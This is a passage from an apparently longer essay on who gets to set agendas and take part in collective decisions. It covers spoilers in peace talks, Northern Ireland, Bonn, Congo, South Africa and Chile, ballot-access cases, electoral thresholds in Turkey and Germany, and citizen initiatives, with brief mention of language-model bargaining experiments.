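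In each study, the same model played all three roles, the payoffs were public, and each game had one final offer. Both models were more than a year old when the results appeared. A stronger model might work out without help who would veto a plan, but it might also be better at finding a plan that passed at someone else's expense.

### What makes a setter stronger or weaker

Voters accept more of what a setter wants when the fallback frightens them, as Oregon's school budgets suggest. Setters also have more power when they don't need every vote. Under majority rule, the language models repeatedly made deals that harmed one group, but the same kind of offer failed under unanimity. Unanimity may still leave everyone with the fallback, because the power to veto a plan doesn't include the power to propose a better one.

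Agenda setters also benefit from the right to decide when voting stops, as the experiments with chairs show, and from having a weak partner who is easy to identify. In the field, their power seems greatest within their own remit and where other people have little reason to pay attention.

Agenda setters do worse when they can't tell what others will accept, when voters punish greed, or when people refuse to betray former partners. But uncertainty and loyalty often led to fairer treatment within a coalition while someone outside it got nothing.

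A negotiation over the long-term future would attract far more attention than most committee votes, so a setter should find it harder to rely on other people's inattention. But a race for space could be a much worse fallback than an underfunded school. If the parties negotiated only once, they would also have less reason to fear retaliation for abandoning a partner. The experiments can't show how these effects would balance, since even the high-stakes ones involved sums that participants could easily afford to lose.

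## Who is invited to peace talks and constitutional conventions

Somebody has to choose who negotiates the end of a war. Every extra party that must agree can block a deal, but a party left out may be able to wreck it. *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, a 1997 article by Stephen Stedman, defines spoilers as leaders and parties who think a negotiated peace threatens their power, worldview and interests, and who use violence to undermine it.

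Mediators have no settled rule for choosing who takes part in peace talks. Salzman (2008), in *Armed Groups in Peace Processes*, found no clear strategy for deciding which armed groups joined the talks that ended the Second Congolese War. Lanz (2011), in *Who Gets a Seat at the Table?*, suggests that two considerations matter in practice: whether including a party makes a lasting settlement more likely, and whether it fits the values of the mediators and their sponsors. The hard cases are groups that are necessary for a settlement but embarrassing for mediators to meet.

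### Wars with more parties last longer

Cunningham (2006) collected monthly data on the parties to every civil war that began after the Second World War. Wars lasted longer when more actors had to approve a settlement ("veto players"). In a 2011 book chapter, *The effects of veto players on conflict severity*, Cunningham reports that a war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last 13 years as a war with two.

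Cunningham argues that with more veto players, fewer agreements are acceptable to all of them, and each knows less about what the others would accept. Alliances also shift, and a party may hold out, hoping to get better terms by signing last.

This is weaker evidence for inviting fewer groups than it may seem. An armed group is a veto player because it can keep fighting, whether or not it is invited. Cunningham contrasts Burundi, where talks lasted a decade, with Rwanda, where two combatants reached an agreement fairly early. But less than a year later, Rwandan extremists who opposed sharing power led a genocide.

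### What happens to the groups left out

In *Partial Peace*, Nilsson (2008) studied 82 peace agreements in 40 civil conflicts from 1989 to 2004, counting peace as broken if fighting killed at least 25 people in a year. In conflicts with several rebel groups, the risk of renewed fighting was 84% higher if an agreement left out at least one of them. The risk of fighting was about twice as high for a group that hadn't signed as for one that had.

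Leaving a group out of a peace agreement had no detectable effect on whether the signatories kept the peace with one another. In Colombia, the government's 1991 agreement with the EPL, a rebel group, held for 13 years even though two larger groups, the FARC and the ELN, fought on. Nilsson argues that this is because signatories usually expect excluded groups to keep fighting and take this into account before they sign.

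The 84% figure is fragile, because the effect lost statistical significance when Nilsson adjusted for the number of parties differently. Nilsson also counted every group that hadn't signed as excluded, including any that refused to come. Groups that refuse may be more determined to fight, so an invitation wouldn't necessarily have halved their risk.

In a closer comparison, summarised by the War Prevention Initiative, S. Ghais (2019) studied Chad and the Philippines. In both countries, the government negotiated with one rebel group and excluded another, which kept fighting. The two Chadian groups had the same grievances and goal, which makes it more likely that exclusion itself mattered. Two cases are too few to show how often excluded groups keep fighting.

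### Guests without weapons

Nilsson later studied civil society, which includes religious associations, trade unions, women's organisations and human rights groups. Of 83 peace agreements, 28 gave these groups a role, and the risk that the signatories would return to war was 64% lower after those agreements, according to a summary by Conciliation Resources. An agreement counted even if it only promised civil society a part in carrying it out, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of taking part in the talks.

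*Women's Participation in Peace Negotiations and the Durability of Peace* (Krause, Krause and Bränfors, 2018) covers 82 peace agreements from 1989 to 2011. Agreements with local women among the signatories had a 90% to 95% lower risk of failure than those without, after adjusting for features of the war and the country. The study found no significant effect from provisions for including civil society.

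The estimate for women signatories is very large, but it depends on only six peace processes, those in El Salvador, Guatemala, Northern Ireland, Papua New Guinea, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Liberia. Krause and colleagues think women delegates helped by working with women's groups outside the talks, which suggested provisions and later pressed governments to carry them out. In Guatemala, a woman in the rebel delegation talked regularly with groups that had no seats. But in Papua New Guinea, the only woman delegate had close links to such groups and little influence on the agreement.

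Being invited to talks may do little for a group whose delegates lack authority. In *Power Over Presence*, Good (2024) recorded the positions of 2,299 delegates to talks that produced 116 comprehensive agreements. Agreements were more likely to mention women's needs or rights when women held powerful positions, such as negotiator or signatory. Having women in weaker positions, such as observer, made no clear difference. A convener who admitted the Devotees only as observers could therefore claim to have included them without giving them much chance of getting a temple.

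### Easier conflicts may also be more inclusive

All these comparisons could overstate the effect of inviting more people, because conveners may invite more when peace is already likely. Suppose there are 100 easy conflicts, in which peace lasts 80% of the time, and 100 hard ones, in which it lasts 40% of the time. If civil society joins the talks in 60 of the easy conflicts and 20 of the hard ones, and this has no effect on whether peace lasts, peace will still last in 70% of the conflicts with civil society at the talks and 53% of the others.

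Researchers can adjust for measurable differences, such as a country's wealth or the intensity of the fighting. It's much harder to measure leaders' willingness to compromise, which could affect both who is invited and how the talks turn out. Krause and colleagues had too few cases to test for its effect statistically. They argue that it is unlikely to fully explain their finding, because women reached the talks by different routes: some represented rebels, some governments and some civil society. But leaders who were ready to compromise might have been more open to women joining by any of these routes.

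*Constitutional Change and Democratization* (2018) partly avoids the problem by comparing changes over time, as Berry and Fowler did with committee positions in Congress. It covers constitutions that democracies adopted between 1900 and 2015, and finds that agreements among a broad range of political forces strengthened liberal democracy, as its theory predicted. But a change in the political mood could have produced both the broad agreements and the stronger democracy.

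### Northern Ireland: an election and a code of conduct

In Northern Ireland, voters chose which parties would negotiate. The British government held an election in May 1996 for a forum of 110 members, and the ten parties with the most votes could send teams to the talks. Ninety seats came from constituencies, and each of the ten parties received two more. Four parties had only these extra seats, including the Northern Ireland Women's Coalition, with about 1% of the vote, and two small parties linked to loyalist paramilitaries, armed groups that wanted Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom.

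The small loyalist parties mattered because a decision needed the support of parties that had won majorities of both the unionist and the nationalist vote in 1996. Two of the five unionist parties walked out in 1997, including the Democratic Unionists, the second largest. The Ulster Unionists, who stayed, had won only about 46% of the vote for the five parties, but with the two loyalist parties they had about 57%. A stricter entry rule that kept the loyalists out could have left the talks unable to reach a valid agreement.

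To join the talks, each party had to win votes and also accept six principles drawn up by a commission under George Mitchell, a former US senator. Parties had to commit to exclusively peaceful means and to the eventual disarmament of all paramilitary groups. They also had to renounce force as a way of influencing the talks and agree to use only peaceful methods to change any part of an agreement they disliked.

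Sinn Féin, the political ally of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), won 15% of the vote but couldn't join when the talks opened because the IRA had ended its ceasefire that February. The IRA restored the ceasefire in July 1997, and Sinn Féin entered the talks in September after accepting the principles, without having to give up its goal of a united Ireland. In early 1998, Sinn Féin and one of the loyalist parties each spent a few weeks outside the talks after killings attributed to their armed allies. Both returned before the agreement in April.

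These conditions restricted a party's conduct but not its goals. They gave Sinn Féin a way into the talks and a reason to want the ceasefire to last. Two unionist parties left because Sinn Féin was expected to join. But the Democratic Unionists then opposed the agreement by campaigning rather than by violence, and 71% of voters approved it.

### Bonn: no way to earn a seat

The United Nations brought four Afghan delegations to Bonn in November 2001, soon after the US invasion. One represented the Northern Alliance, which had taken Kabul two weeks earlier, and the other three represented exiles, including supporters of the former king. The Taliban still held Kandahar when the talks began, but they had no delegation. The agreement created an interim government under Hamid Karzai, with Northern Alliance leaders in charge of defence, the interior and foreign affairs.

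The case for excluding the Taliban was strong. They had sheltered al-Qaeda, they were close to defeat, and the Northern Alliance might have refused to negotiate with them. These objections were partly about conduct, but unlike Sinn Féin, the Taliban had no list of conditions that they, or a faction willing to break with the leadership, could meet to join later.

The Taliban regrouped, fought a long insurgency and retook Kabul in 2021. Lakhdar Brahimi, the UN envoy who had chaired the 2001 Bonn talks, came to regard the Taliban's absence from them as a serious mistake. It's hard to know whether including them would have changed much, because the insurgency also benefited from havens in Pakistan and anger at corrupt officials. In 2020 the United States and the Taliban signed an agreement on withdrawing foreign troops, after talks that this time excluded the Afghan government.

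### Congo: an invitation won by force

Who should join peace talks was in dispute in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2025. The M23, a rebel group with Rwandan backing, captured Goma in January and Bukavu in February, the two largest cities in the country's east. President Félix Tshisekedi had long refused to negotiate directly with the M23 and wanted to deal with Rwanda instead. In March his government agreed to send a delegation to meet the rebels in Angola, but the M23 pulled out after the European Union imposed sanctions on some of its leaders.

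The solution was for Congo to negotiate with Rwanda in Washington and with the M23 in Qatar. In December the presidents of Congo and Rwanda met in Washington to endorse their agreement, which the M23 had not signed. Within a week the M23 had captured another city, Uvira.

The M23 had signed a framework for peace in Qatar only a month earlier, so it was not simply an outsider wrecking a deal. A seat at those separate talks hadn't stopped it from fighting. The timing of the government's change of mind suggests that capturing cities helped the M23 get its invitation. Admitting whoever can do the most damage may be necessary to end a war, but like a fallback based on power, it gives other groups a reason to seize something first.

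### Can a convener bind the guests?

A convener can also admit a party but try to limit what it may decide. Elster's *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* distinguishes two kinds of limits on an assembly that writes a constitution. Those who convene the assembly or choose its members impose upstream constraints before it starts work. Downstream constraints arise because somebody else must ratify the result.

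Limits placed on a constitutional assembly in advance often fail. In 1787 the Continental Congress told the Philadelphia convention to propose changes to the Articles of Confederation. The delegates instead wrote a new constitution and decided that it would need approval from conventions in nine states, rather than from the legislatures of all thirteen. In France in 1789, many delegates had instructions to vote by estate, which would have let the clergy and nobility outvote everyone else by two to one. The assembly ignored these instructions and counted individual votes. Elster expects such defiance, since countries usually call an assembly because the existing authorities have failed.

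South Africa's negotiators found a way to hold a constitutional assembly to limits set before it was elected. In the early 1990s, the white minority government feared that an elected assembly would let the African National Congress (ANC) write the constitution alone, while the ANC wanted elected representatives to write it. As a compromise, unelected party delegations agreed in 1993 on an interim constitution and a set of binding principles. The assembly elected in 1994 then wrote the final constitution, which needed a two-thirds majority. The ANC had just under 64% of the seats, too few to pass it alone.

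A new Constitutional Court had to check the text against the principles, which eventually numbered 34. In September 1996 it rejected the first version, partly for giving the provinces too little power, and in December it approved a revised one. The principles worked better than the instructions to the Philadelphia convention because an independent body could enforce them and the main parties still had reasons to accept its ruling.

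The 1993 talks had 26 participants, but the chair could declare "sufficient consensus" without unanimity. In practice this usually required the ANC and the government to agree, so smaller parties had no veto. The rule made agreement easier, but the Inkatha Freedom Party, which had a large Zulu following, objected and walked out. It joined the 1994 election only about a week before voting began, after months of deadly violence between its supporters and the ANC's. The negotiators also added the last of the 34 principles, on self-determination for cultural communities, to draw in white Afrikaners who wanted their own state.

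### Chile's two drafts

Chile tried to replace its constitution twice in three years, with different rules for choosing and limiting the authors.

| | Constitutional Convention, 2021–22 | Constitutional Council, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Elected members | 155, including 17 in seats reserved for Indigenous peoples | 51, including one Indigenous member |
| Who could run | Parties and lists of independents | Party lists, which could include independents |
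| First draft | The convention's own | 24 experts appointed by Congress |
| Votes needed to adopt a provision | Two-thirds | Three-fifths |
| Limits agreed beforehand | A few, such as respect for democracy, treaties and court judgments | 12 principles, with a panel of jurists to enforce them |
| Weaker side | The right, with 37 seats | The left, with 16 seats |
| Seats needed to block a provision | 52 | 21 |
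| Referendum result | 62% against | 56% against |

A high threshold protects only groups with enough seats to block a proposal. In each body one side fell short, so the thresholds did not force the left and right to compromise. The first body's draft declared Chile a "plurinational" state and replaced the Senate. In the second body, the right had a large enough majority to make the experts' draft, which had broad cross-party support, more conservative.

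Different electorates may help explain the first defeat. Voting was voluntary in the 2021 election, when turnout was a little over 40%, but compulsory in the 2022 referendum, when turnout was about 86%. This difference can't explain the second defeat, because voting was compulsory in both the 2023 election and the referendum that followed.

The 12 principles were more specific than the earlier limits. One described the Chilean nation as "one and indivisible", which left little room for another plurinational draft. But the principles couldn't make the text acceptable to voters, who rejected it for several reasons, including distrust of politicians. In each referendum, voters could only accept the draft or keep the existing constitution. Chile's drafters either misjudged how much voters would accept or preferred to risk losing. In South Africa, by contrast, the ANC needed votes from other parties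 to adopt a text.

### Conduct and belief

None of these processes quite made belief a condition of entry, which would have meant, for example, requiring Sinn Féin to accept British rule before it could join talks on the subject. Some countries do vet election candidates for their views. The South African and Chilean principles restricted the constitution's text rather than the members' opinions. A Chilean who wanted a plurinational state could still stand for election, take a seat and argue for it, but could not get it into the constitution. For a group that cares mainly about one forbidden result, this may be little better than exclusion.

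Conditions on conduct can favour one side too. Suppose parties could join talks about space only if they promised not to launch probes until the talks ended. This would delay the Builders without requiring the Preservers to give up anything. In Northern Ireland, the demand for disarmament likewise fell mainly on parties with armed allies. But the Builders could keep the promise and still argue for settling every galaxy, which they could not do if they first had to agree that wild space is sacred.

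Conduct is also easier to check than intentions. Stedman sorted spoilers into limited, greedy and total types. According to GSDRC's *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, a summary of the article, no agreement can accommodate a total spoiler, but a greedy one may settle if war becomes damaging enough. To use this advice, a mediator has to judge what a group wants, and GSDRC warns that a mediator's own commitments and interests can distort that judgement. A mediator can observe whether a ceasefire is holding. When the IRA bombed London in February 1996, many people would have called it, as Sinn Féin's ally, a total spoiler. The talks had to settle only whether the IRA had stopped its attacks, not whether that label was correct.

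## Ballot access rules and electoral thresholds

An election needs entry rules published in advance, whereas mediators can decide case by case whom to invite to peace talks. A party may have to collect signatures or pay a deposit to get on the ballot, and then win a minimum share of the vote to get seats. In some places, officials also judge whether its candidates hold acceptable beliefs.

### Getting on the ballot

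In 1968, Ohio let a party stay on the ballot if it had won 10% of the last vote for governor. A new party needed signatures equal to 15% of that vote and had to file them by 7 February to take part in November's presidential election. Supporters of George Wallace, the segregationist former governor of Alabama, formed a party in January and gathered more than 450,000 signatures in six months, which was enough to qualify, but they missed the deadline. In *Williams v. Rhodes* (1968), the US Supreme Court struck down Ohio's rules as a whole and put Wallace's party on the ballot.

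In 1971, in *Jenness v. Fortson*, the US Supreme Court upheld a Georgia law that required signatures from 5% of registered voters. The justices said a state may require a "significant modicum of support" before it prints a party's candidate on the ballot. As evidence that the system was open, they noted that two candidates had recently qualified by petition and then won the most votes in Georgia. But those candidates were George Wallace and the Republican nominee for governor, so their success didn't show that a small movement could qualify.

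Ohio was back in court after John Anderson, a Republican congressman, announced an independent run for president on 24 April 1980, when the state's 20 March deadline for independents had already passed. His supporters filed about 14,500 signatures in May, though Ohio required only 5,000. In *Anderson v. Celebrezze* (1983), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four against the deadline. The majority said judges should weigh the harm a rule does to voters and candidates against the state's reasons for it, and ask whether those reasons make the burden necessary.

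| Case | Ohio's reason | The justices' answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Two-party politics encourages compromise | The rules favoured two particular parties, which have no right to a permanent monopoly |
| 1968 | Vote splitting could elect someone most voters oppose | This is a real concern, but new parties can't grow if they must be able to win before they may run |
| 1968 | Long ballots confuse voters | 42 states asked for signatures from 1% of voters or fewer, with no significant problems |
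| 1983 | Voters need time to learn about candidates | They don't need seven months, and excluding candidates may leave them less informed |
| 1983 | Everyone should face the same deadline | The major parties could choose their nominees in August and still appear on the ballot |
| 1983 | Early deadlines keep politics stable | This meant protecting existing parties from competition |

Five other independents had met the 1980 deadline, all from small parties with firm ideologies. The deadline mainly hurt voters who became dissatisfied during the campaign. If registration for talks about space closed years in advance, the early deadline would similarly favour established creeds over views people developed in response to the proposals.

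### Do entry rules reduce the number of candidates?

*Ballot Access Restrictions and Candidate Entry in Elections* (Stratmann, 2005) compared elections to the lower houses of US state legislatures in 1998 and 2000. Higher filing fees were associated with fewer candidates of all kinds, and deterred minor parties more than major ones. Stricter signature rules were associated with fewer major-party candidates.

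Comparisons between states can mislead because a state may adopt strict rules in response to strong challengers. *The impact of ballot access restrictions on electoral competition* (Drometer and Rincke, 2008) uses the 1968 ruling to avoid this problem, since the ruling forced Ohio to change its rules. By 1972, Ohio required congressional candidates outside the major parties to collect signatures equal to only 1% of the last vote for governor in their district. The paper compares Ohio with Illinois, which had a similar population and income and did not change its rules.

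| Minor-party and independent candidates per congressional district | 1952–68 | 1970–84 |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Illinois | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Ohio's average rose by 0.43 and Illinois's by 0.07, a difference of 0.36. Drometer and Rincke's main regressions give a smaller effect of 0.25 to 0.31, or about one extra candidate for every three or four districts. Illinois had strict rules of its own, which may have held back an increase that would have happened anyway. When Drometer and Rincke added three states with looser rules and used only the years up to 1976, the estimate fell to about 0.22. The effect seems real, though the study measures the number of candidates, not the votes they won.

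### How a threshold discards votes

An electoral threshold denies seats to any party below a set share of the vote. Suppose parties below it win a fraction *w* of all votes, and the others divide the seats in proportion to their own votes. A party with vote share *v* then gets this share of the seats:

*v*/(1 − *w*)

Turkey's November 2002 election is an extreme example. Parties needed 10% of the national vote to win seats, and only two of the 18 reached it. The votes and actual seats below come from *Yumak and Sadak v. Turkey* (2008), a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. The middle column shows how the 550 seats would have been divided in strict proportion to the national vote.

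| Party | Vote | Proportional seats | Actual seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice and Development (AKP) | 34.3% | 188 | 363 |
| Republican People's Party | 19.4% | 107 | 178 |
| True Path | 9.5% | 53 | 0 |
| Nationalist Movement (MHP) | 8.4% | 46 | 0 |
| Young Party | 7.3% | 40 | 0 |
| DEHAP, a pro-Kurdish party | 6.2% | 34 | 0 |
| Motherland | 5.1% | 28 | 0 |
| Others | 9.8% | 54 | 9 independents |

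In Turkey's 2002 election, unsuccessful candidates received 45.3% of the vote, so a party needed only a little over 27% to expect a majority of the seats. Dividing the seats in proportion to the remaining votes would have given the AKP 63% of them. It got 66%, because Turkey allocated seats province by province with a method that favours large parties. With about a third of the vote, the AKP finished four seats short of a two-thirds majority.

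The losses were especially stark in the south-eastern province of Şırnak, where DEHAP won about 46% of the vote but no seats. The AKP took two of the province's three seats with 14%, and an independent took the third with less than 10%.

A threshold could do even more damage in an assembly with many small value systems. If the Builders won 20% of the vote and ten religious traditions won 8% each, a 10% threshold would give the Builders every seat.

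### Votes that move before election day

The French political scientist Maurice Duverger distinguished the mechanical effect of an electoral system, which turns votes into seats, from its psychological effect on people who anticipate the result. Suppose 6% of voters favour a party and the threshold is 5%. If a third of them expect the party to fall short and vote for another, it gets 4% and misses the threshold. Donors and ambitious candidates have similar reasons to leave, which makes the party look weaker still. Conversely, supporters of a large party sometimes vote for a small ally to lift it over the threshold.

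Counting the votes cast for parties that win no seats understates the effect of a threshold. In Turkey's 1991 election, only 0.5% of votes went to such parties, although the threshold was already 10%. Some small parties had put their candidates on larger parties' lists, so their supporters had to vote for a different party. The official figures still count those votes as represented.

### Strasbourg accepts 10%

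Two DEHAP candidates from Şırnak took Turkey to the European Court of Human Rights over its 10% electoral threshold. The threshold was the highest in Europe, where 5% was closer to common practice. The judges called a 10% threshold excessive in general, but ruled by 13 votes to four that Turkey's had not violated the right to free elections.

The majority accepted that Turkey could try to prevent a fragmented parliament, and blamed the 2002 result partly on an economic and political crisis. They also relied on the fact that parties had ways to get around the threshold. In 2007, DEHAP's successor ran its candidates as independents, who faced no threshold, and won 20 seats. Independents had to pay a deposit, which they forfeited if they lost, and unlike parties, they had no right to broadcast on television or radio.

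The four dissenters replied that parliament could close these routes at any time. They also argued that if small parties could enter parliament anyway, the threshold no longer prevented fragmentation and mainly handicapped those parties during elections. The second argument is stronger, since the majority itself admitted that the parties' strategies worked against the threshold's purpose.

Incumbents can try to benefit from lowering a barrier as well as from raising one. Turkey cut its electoral threshold to 7% in 2022, in a law prepared jointly by members of the governing AKP and its ally, the MHP, according to Freedom House's *The Impact of Turkey's Recent Amendments to the Electoral Laws* (2023). Reuters (2022) reported that polls at the time put the MHP at about 7%. The MHP was probably safe already, because since 2018 parties in an alliance had been able to meet the threshold with their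 combined vote. Al-Monitor's *Turkey revises election law in risky bid to block breakaway conservatives* (2022) describes another widely suspected motive, to divide the opposition. A lower threshold could tempt small parties to leave the opposition alliance and run alone.

### Germany's 5% clause

Germany has long required parties to win 5% of the national vote, with an exception for any party that won at least three constituencies. In 2023 the three governing parties removed the exception, which threatened two opposition parties. The Left had kept its seats in 2021 only through the exception, and the Christian Social Union (CSU), which runs only in Bavaria, had won just 5.2% nationally.

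The Federal Constitutional Court ruled seven to one that the clause in this form was unconstitutional (*The 2023 Federal Elections Act is largely compatible with the Basic Law*, 2024). The judges agreed that a 5% threshold can help prevent a splintered parliament. But the CSU never competes for voters with its larger sister party, the CDU, and always forms a joint parliamentary group with it, so excluding the CSU would not reduce the number of groups in parliament. The judges restored the three-constituency exception until parliament passes a new law.

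The same judges had been stricter about elections to the European Parliament. Kohn (2024), in *On the Threshold to a new electoral law*, explains that they had ruled thresholds unconstitutional in those elections, but in February 2024 cleared the way for Germany to approve an EU decision on thresholds. One reason for their earlier view was that the European Parliament doesn't have to keep a government in office. An assembly that met only to divide space might not have to either, which would weaken the case for a threshold.

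### Judging candidates' beliefs

Signature rules and thresholds test how much support a party has. Vetting can exclude a candidate whom most voters want.

In Iran, the Guardian Council, a body of six clerics and six lawyers, has decided who may run for president. The supreme leader appointed the clerics, and parliament elected the lawyers from candidates nominated by the head of the judiciary, whom the leader also appointed. The constitution required a president to be faithful to the Islamic Republic's principles and its official branch of Islam. The council approved seven of 592 applicants in 2021 and six of 80 in 2024. It rejected Ali Larijani, a former speaker of parliament, both times. The six approved in 2024 included one reformist, Masoud Pezeshkian, who won the election.

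Hong Kong introduced a Candidate Eligibility Review Committee in 2021, after Beijing decided that only "patriots" should govern the city. The chief executive appoints its members. The city's national security committee advises them on candidates, based on police checks, and no court may review a rejection made on that advice. The review committee approved 153 of 154 candidates for the legislature in 2021, rejecting one who held a public post. It approved all 161 in 2025.

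Hong Kong's 2021 election was not necessarily more open than Iran's, although Hong Kong approved over 99% of applicants and Iran about 1%. Many Iranian applicants had no realistic chance of winning. In Hong Kong, as with nondecisions, most of the exclusion happened before anyone applied. Candidates first needed nominations from all five sections of a largely pro-Beijing committee, many opposition leaders were in jail or exile, and the main pro-democracy parties put nobody forward. The overhaul that introduced the nomination requirement also cut the number of directly elected seats from 35 out of 70 to 20 out of 90.

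### The case for having gates

Without entry rules, a ballot can become unreadable. In 1999, voters for the upper house of New South Wales received a ballot paper about a metre wide, listing 264 candidates. This risk doesn't justify Ohio's 15% signature requirement, since most US states had avoided the problem with requirements of 1% or less.

It's harder to tell how much thresholds help parliaments work, because divisions between parties can matter more than their number. In the Netherlands, where a party needs only about 0.7% of the vote for a seat, 17 parties entered parliament in 2021 and forming a government took 299 days. But Belgium, which has a 5% threshold in each constituency, took 541 days to form one after its 2010 election.

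The most serious argument for restricting which parties can run or win seats is that a party might win an election and then abolish elections. A threshold is poor protection against this. A 5% rule would have kept the Nazis out of the German parliament in 1928, when they won 2.6%, but not in July 1932, when they won 37%. Modern Germany allows its Constitutional Court to ban parties that seek to destroy the democratic order. In 2017 the court refused to ban the far-right NPD because it found that the party had such aims but was too weak to have a realistic chance of achieving them. Unlike Hong Kong's candidate-vetting committee, the court had to hear the party's defence and publish its reasons.

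A similar test for a space assembly could exclude a group that was trying to end everyone else's right to take part and had some chance of succeeding. It would not exclude the Preservers merely for wanting all of space left untouched.

### When incumbents write the entry rules

Until 1951, Ohio required new parties to collect signatures from only 1% of voters to get on the ballot. In the 1948 presidential election, Harry Truman carried the state by about 7,000 votes, while Henry Wallace of the Progressive Party took 1.3%. The legislature then raised the signature requirement to 15%.

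Drometer and Rincke (2008), in *The Design of Political Institutions*, tested whether states generally respond to competition in this way. They used the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which ended literacy tests and other barriers to Black voters. From just before the act to just after it, the average number of candidates for governor rose from 2.1 to 2.8 in southern states, but only from 2.6 to 2.9 elsewhere. They estimate that each additional candidate led a state to require about 7,500 to 10,000 more signatures. However, the act transformed southern politics, so legislators might have tightened the rules for other reasons, such as hostility to the new voters.

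Incumbents who write electoral rules don't always benefit from them. The Free Democrats helped pass Germany's 2023 electoral law, then won 4.3% of the vote in 2025 and lost all their seats.

Judges rarely have proof of what legislators intended, so they look at how a rule works. They are suspicious of a rule that leaves outsiders no other way to compete. Georgia left other ways open by letting voters write in any name, sign several petitions and support independents. Ohio required a new party to find more than 1,200 members to serve as delegates and committee members, none of whom had voted in another party's primary in the previous four years. Judges are also suspicious of a rule that protects the current parties from being replaced. Georgia's rule did not do this, since a party that fell below 20% of the vote had to collect signatures again, while one that reached 20% no longer needed them.

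Other signs are a burden that falls on people with a particular viewpoint, and a restriction that goes further than its stated purpose requires, as in the CSU's case. The Strasbourg judges also expect safeguards against arbitrary rejection in decisions about individual candidates. Changing the rules shortly before an election is suspicious too. Turkey's constitution prevents new electoral laws from applying to elections held within a year.

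Courts still give legislatures a lot of freedom to set these rules. In 1986 the US Supreme Court said that states can restrict the ballot without waiting for evidence of voter confusion. In December 2024 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a small party's challenge to signature rules that apply only to parties without continuous representation in a national or state parliament (*Unsuccessful Organstreit application against signature quorums required in order to nominate candidates*, 2024). In the Anderson case, though, the US justices gave courts a reason to be less trusting, because minor parties and independents have few representatives in the legislatures that write these rules, and legislators may easily ignore their rights.

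## Spreading the power to set the agenda

Entry rules determine who may compete for seats, but the winners can still keep a proposal from reaching a vote. Initiatives, petitions, shared scheduling committees and lotteries let people other than the usual leaders put a question on the agenda. They differ in who may propose, how much effort or money a proposal takes, and what must happen once it is made.

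### A proposal that never reaches the ballot

In 24 US states, citizens who collect enough signatures can put a law or constitutional amendment to a statewide vote without the legislature's consent. The political scientist Elisabeth Gerber argued that this right can change policy even when nobody uses it.

Suppose a legislature has set policy at 80, its ideal, while the median voter wants 50 and an outside group wants 40. Everyone prefers policies closer to their ideal. If the group puts 40 on the ballot, it will win, because 40 is closer to 50 than 80 is. A legislature that expects this can move the policy just far enough that an initiative isn't worth the group's trouble. The table gives the cost of an initiative as the number of units of policy the group would give up to avoid it.

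| Cost of an initiative to the group | Policy the legislature chooses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 10 | 55 |
| 30 | 70 |
| 40 or more | 80 |

With policy at 55, for example, the best proposal for the group that the median voter would accept is 45. The group would gain 10 units, which only covers the cost of an initiative, so no initiative reaches the ballot. The legislature has still given up 25 units.

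A group that wanted 100 could not threaten the legislature in this way, since the median voter would reject anything above 80. But a legislature that isn't sure what voters want may give in to an extreme group, which moves policy away from the median voter.

Gerber (1996), in *Legislative Response to the Threat of Popular Initiatives*, tested the theory on laws that require parental consent for a teenager's abortion. Legislatures in states with initiatives passed laws closer to what their state's median voter wanted than legislatures in states without initiatives did.

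Two deals in California on the same day in June 2018 show how the threat of a ballot measure can push a legislature to act. The property developer Alastair Mactaggart had spent about $3 million to get a privacy law onto the ballot, and withdrew it when the legislature passed one of its own. The soft-drink industry had qualified a measure that would have made all new local taxes harder to pass. It withdrew the measure after the legislature banned new local taxes on soft drinks until 2031. Some legislators disliked the ban but were more afraid of the measure.

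Both threats depended on money. A new law needs about 547,000 valid signatures to reach California's ballot in 2026, and campaigns commonly pay firms millions of dollars to collect them. Colorado once banned such payments, but the US Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1988. In the table, a group that can easily afford an initiative might move the policy to 55, while a poorer group with the same aims would move it only to 70.

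The European Citizens' Initiative is a weaker threat. Its sponsors need a million signatures, with minimum numbers in at least seven EU countries, and normally have a year to collect them. The European Commission must then reply, but it doesn't have to propose a law, and no public vote follows that it could lose. After 1.4 million people signed an initiative against caged farming, the Commission promised a proposal by the end of 2023 but missed the deadline. In 2019 the EU's highest court confirmed, in a case about a different initiative, that the Commission may decline to act. Officials can still learn from the signatures what people care about.

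### Do initiatives bring policy closer to public opinion?

In *Popular Control of Public Policy*, Matsusaka (2010) compared state policies with opinion surveys on ten yes-or-no issues, such as whether to allow the death penalty. State policy matched the majority's preference 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This rate was 18 to 19 percentage points higher in states with initiatives than in states without them.

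*Disentangling the Direct and Indirect Effects of the Initiative Process* (Matsusaka, 2012), a later paper on nine issues, tried to separate the effect of the threat of an initiative from the effect of the votes. States where voters had passed an initiative on the issue were 35 percentage points more likely to have the majority's preferred policy than states without initiatives. States where initiatives were available but remained only a threat were 9 percentage points more likely to have it.

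The 35-point figure doesn't mean that each successful initiative changed the law. Voters in 11 states used initiatives to ban same-sex marriage, for instance, but legislatures in 19 others put similar bans on the ballot themselves. The 9-point figure is uncertain because states with initiatives may differ from the rest in ways that the paper's adjustments for opinion and demographics miss.

In Gerber's model, a legislature that knew what everyone wanted would preempt every initiative that could pass. Yet initiatives succeed regularly, as Robinson (2021) points out, so legislatures must sometimes misjudge voters or prefer to risk losing. Failed initiatives can also change policy. Matsusaka found that when voters rejected a conservative proposal, the state was 21 percentage points more likely to have the liberal policy than a state without initiatives. The legislature may have learned from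 the result, though voters in those states may also have been more liberal to begin with.

In 1996, however, Edward Lascher, Michael Hagen and Steven Rochlin reported that initiatives didn't seem to change how closely policy reflected public opinion, according to Wikisum's notes on their article. They asked why legislators should worry about initiatives, since these are rare outside California and Oregon and often fail.

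The dispute was about how to measure responsiveness. The critics had tested whether more liberal states had more liberal policies, and whether initiatives made this relationship stronger. In *Problems with a methodology used to evaluate the voter initiative* (Matsusaka, Hagen and colleagues, 2001), an exchange with the critics, Matsusaka objected that this method can't show how close policy is to what people want. Suppose voters in three states want tax levels of 40, 50 and 60. If the states set taxes at 70, 80 and 90, policy follows opinion perfectly but is always 30 too high. If all three set taxes at 50, policy doesn't vary with opinion but is never off by more than 10.

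This objection is sound, but it only removes evidence against initiatives. Matsusaka notes that Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, who also compared policies directly with majority opinion, got different estimates of the effects of institutions.

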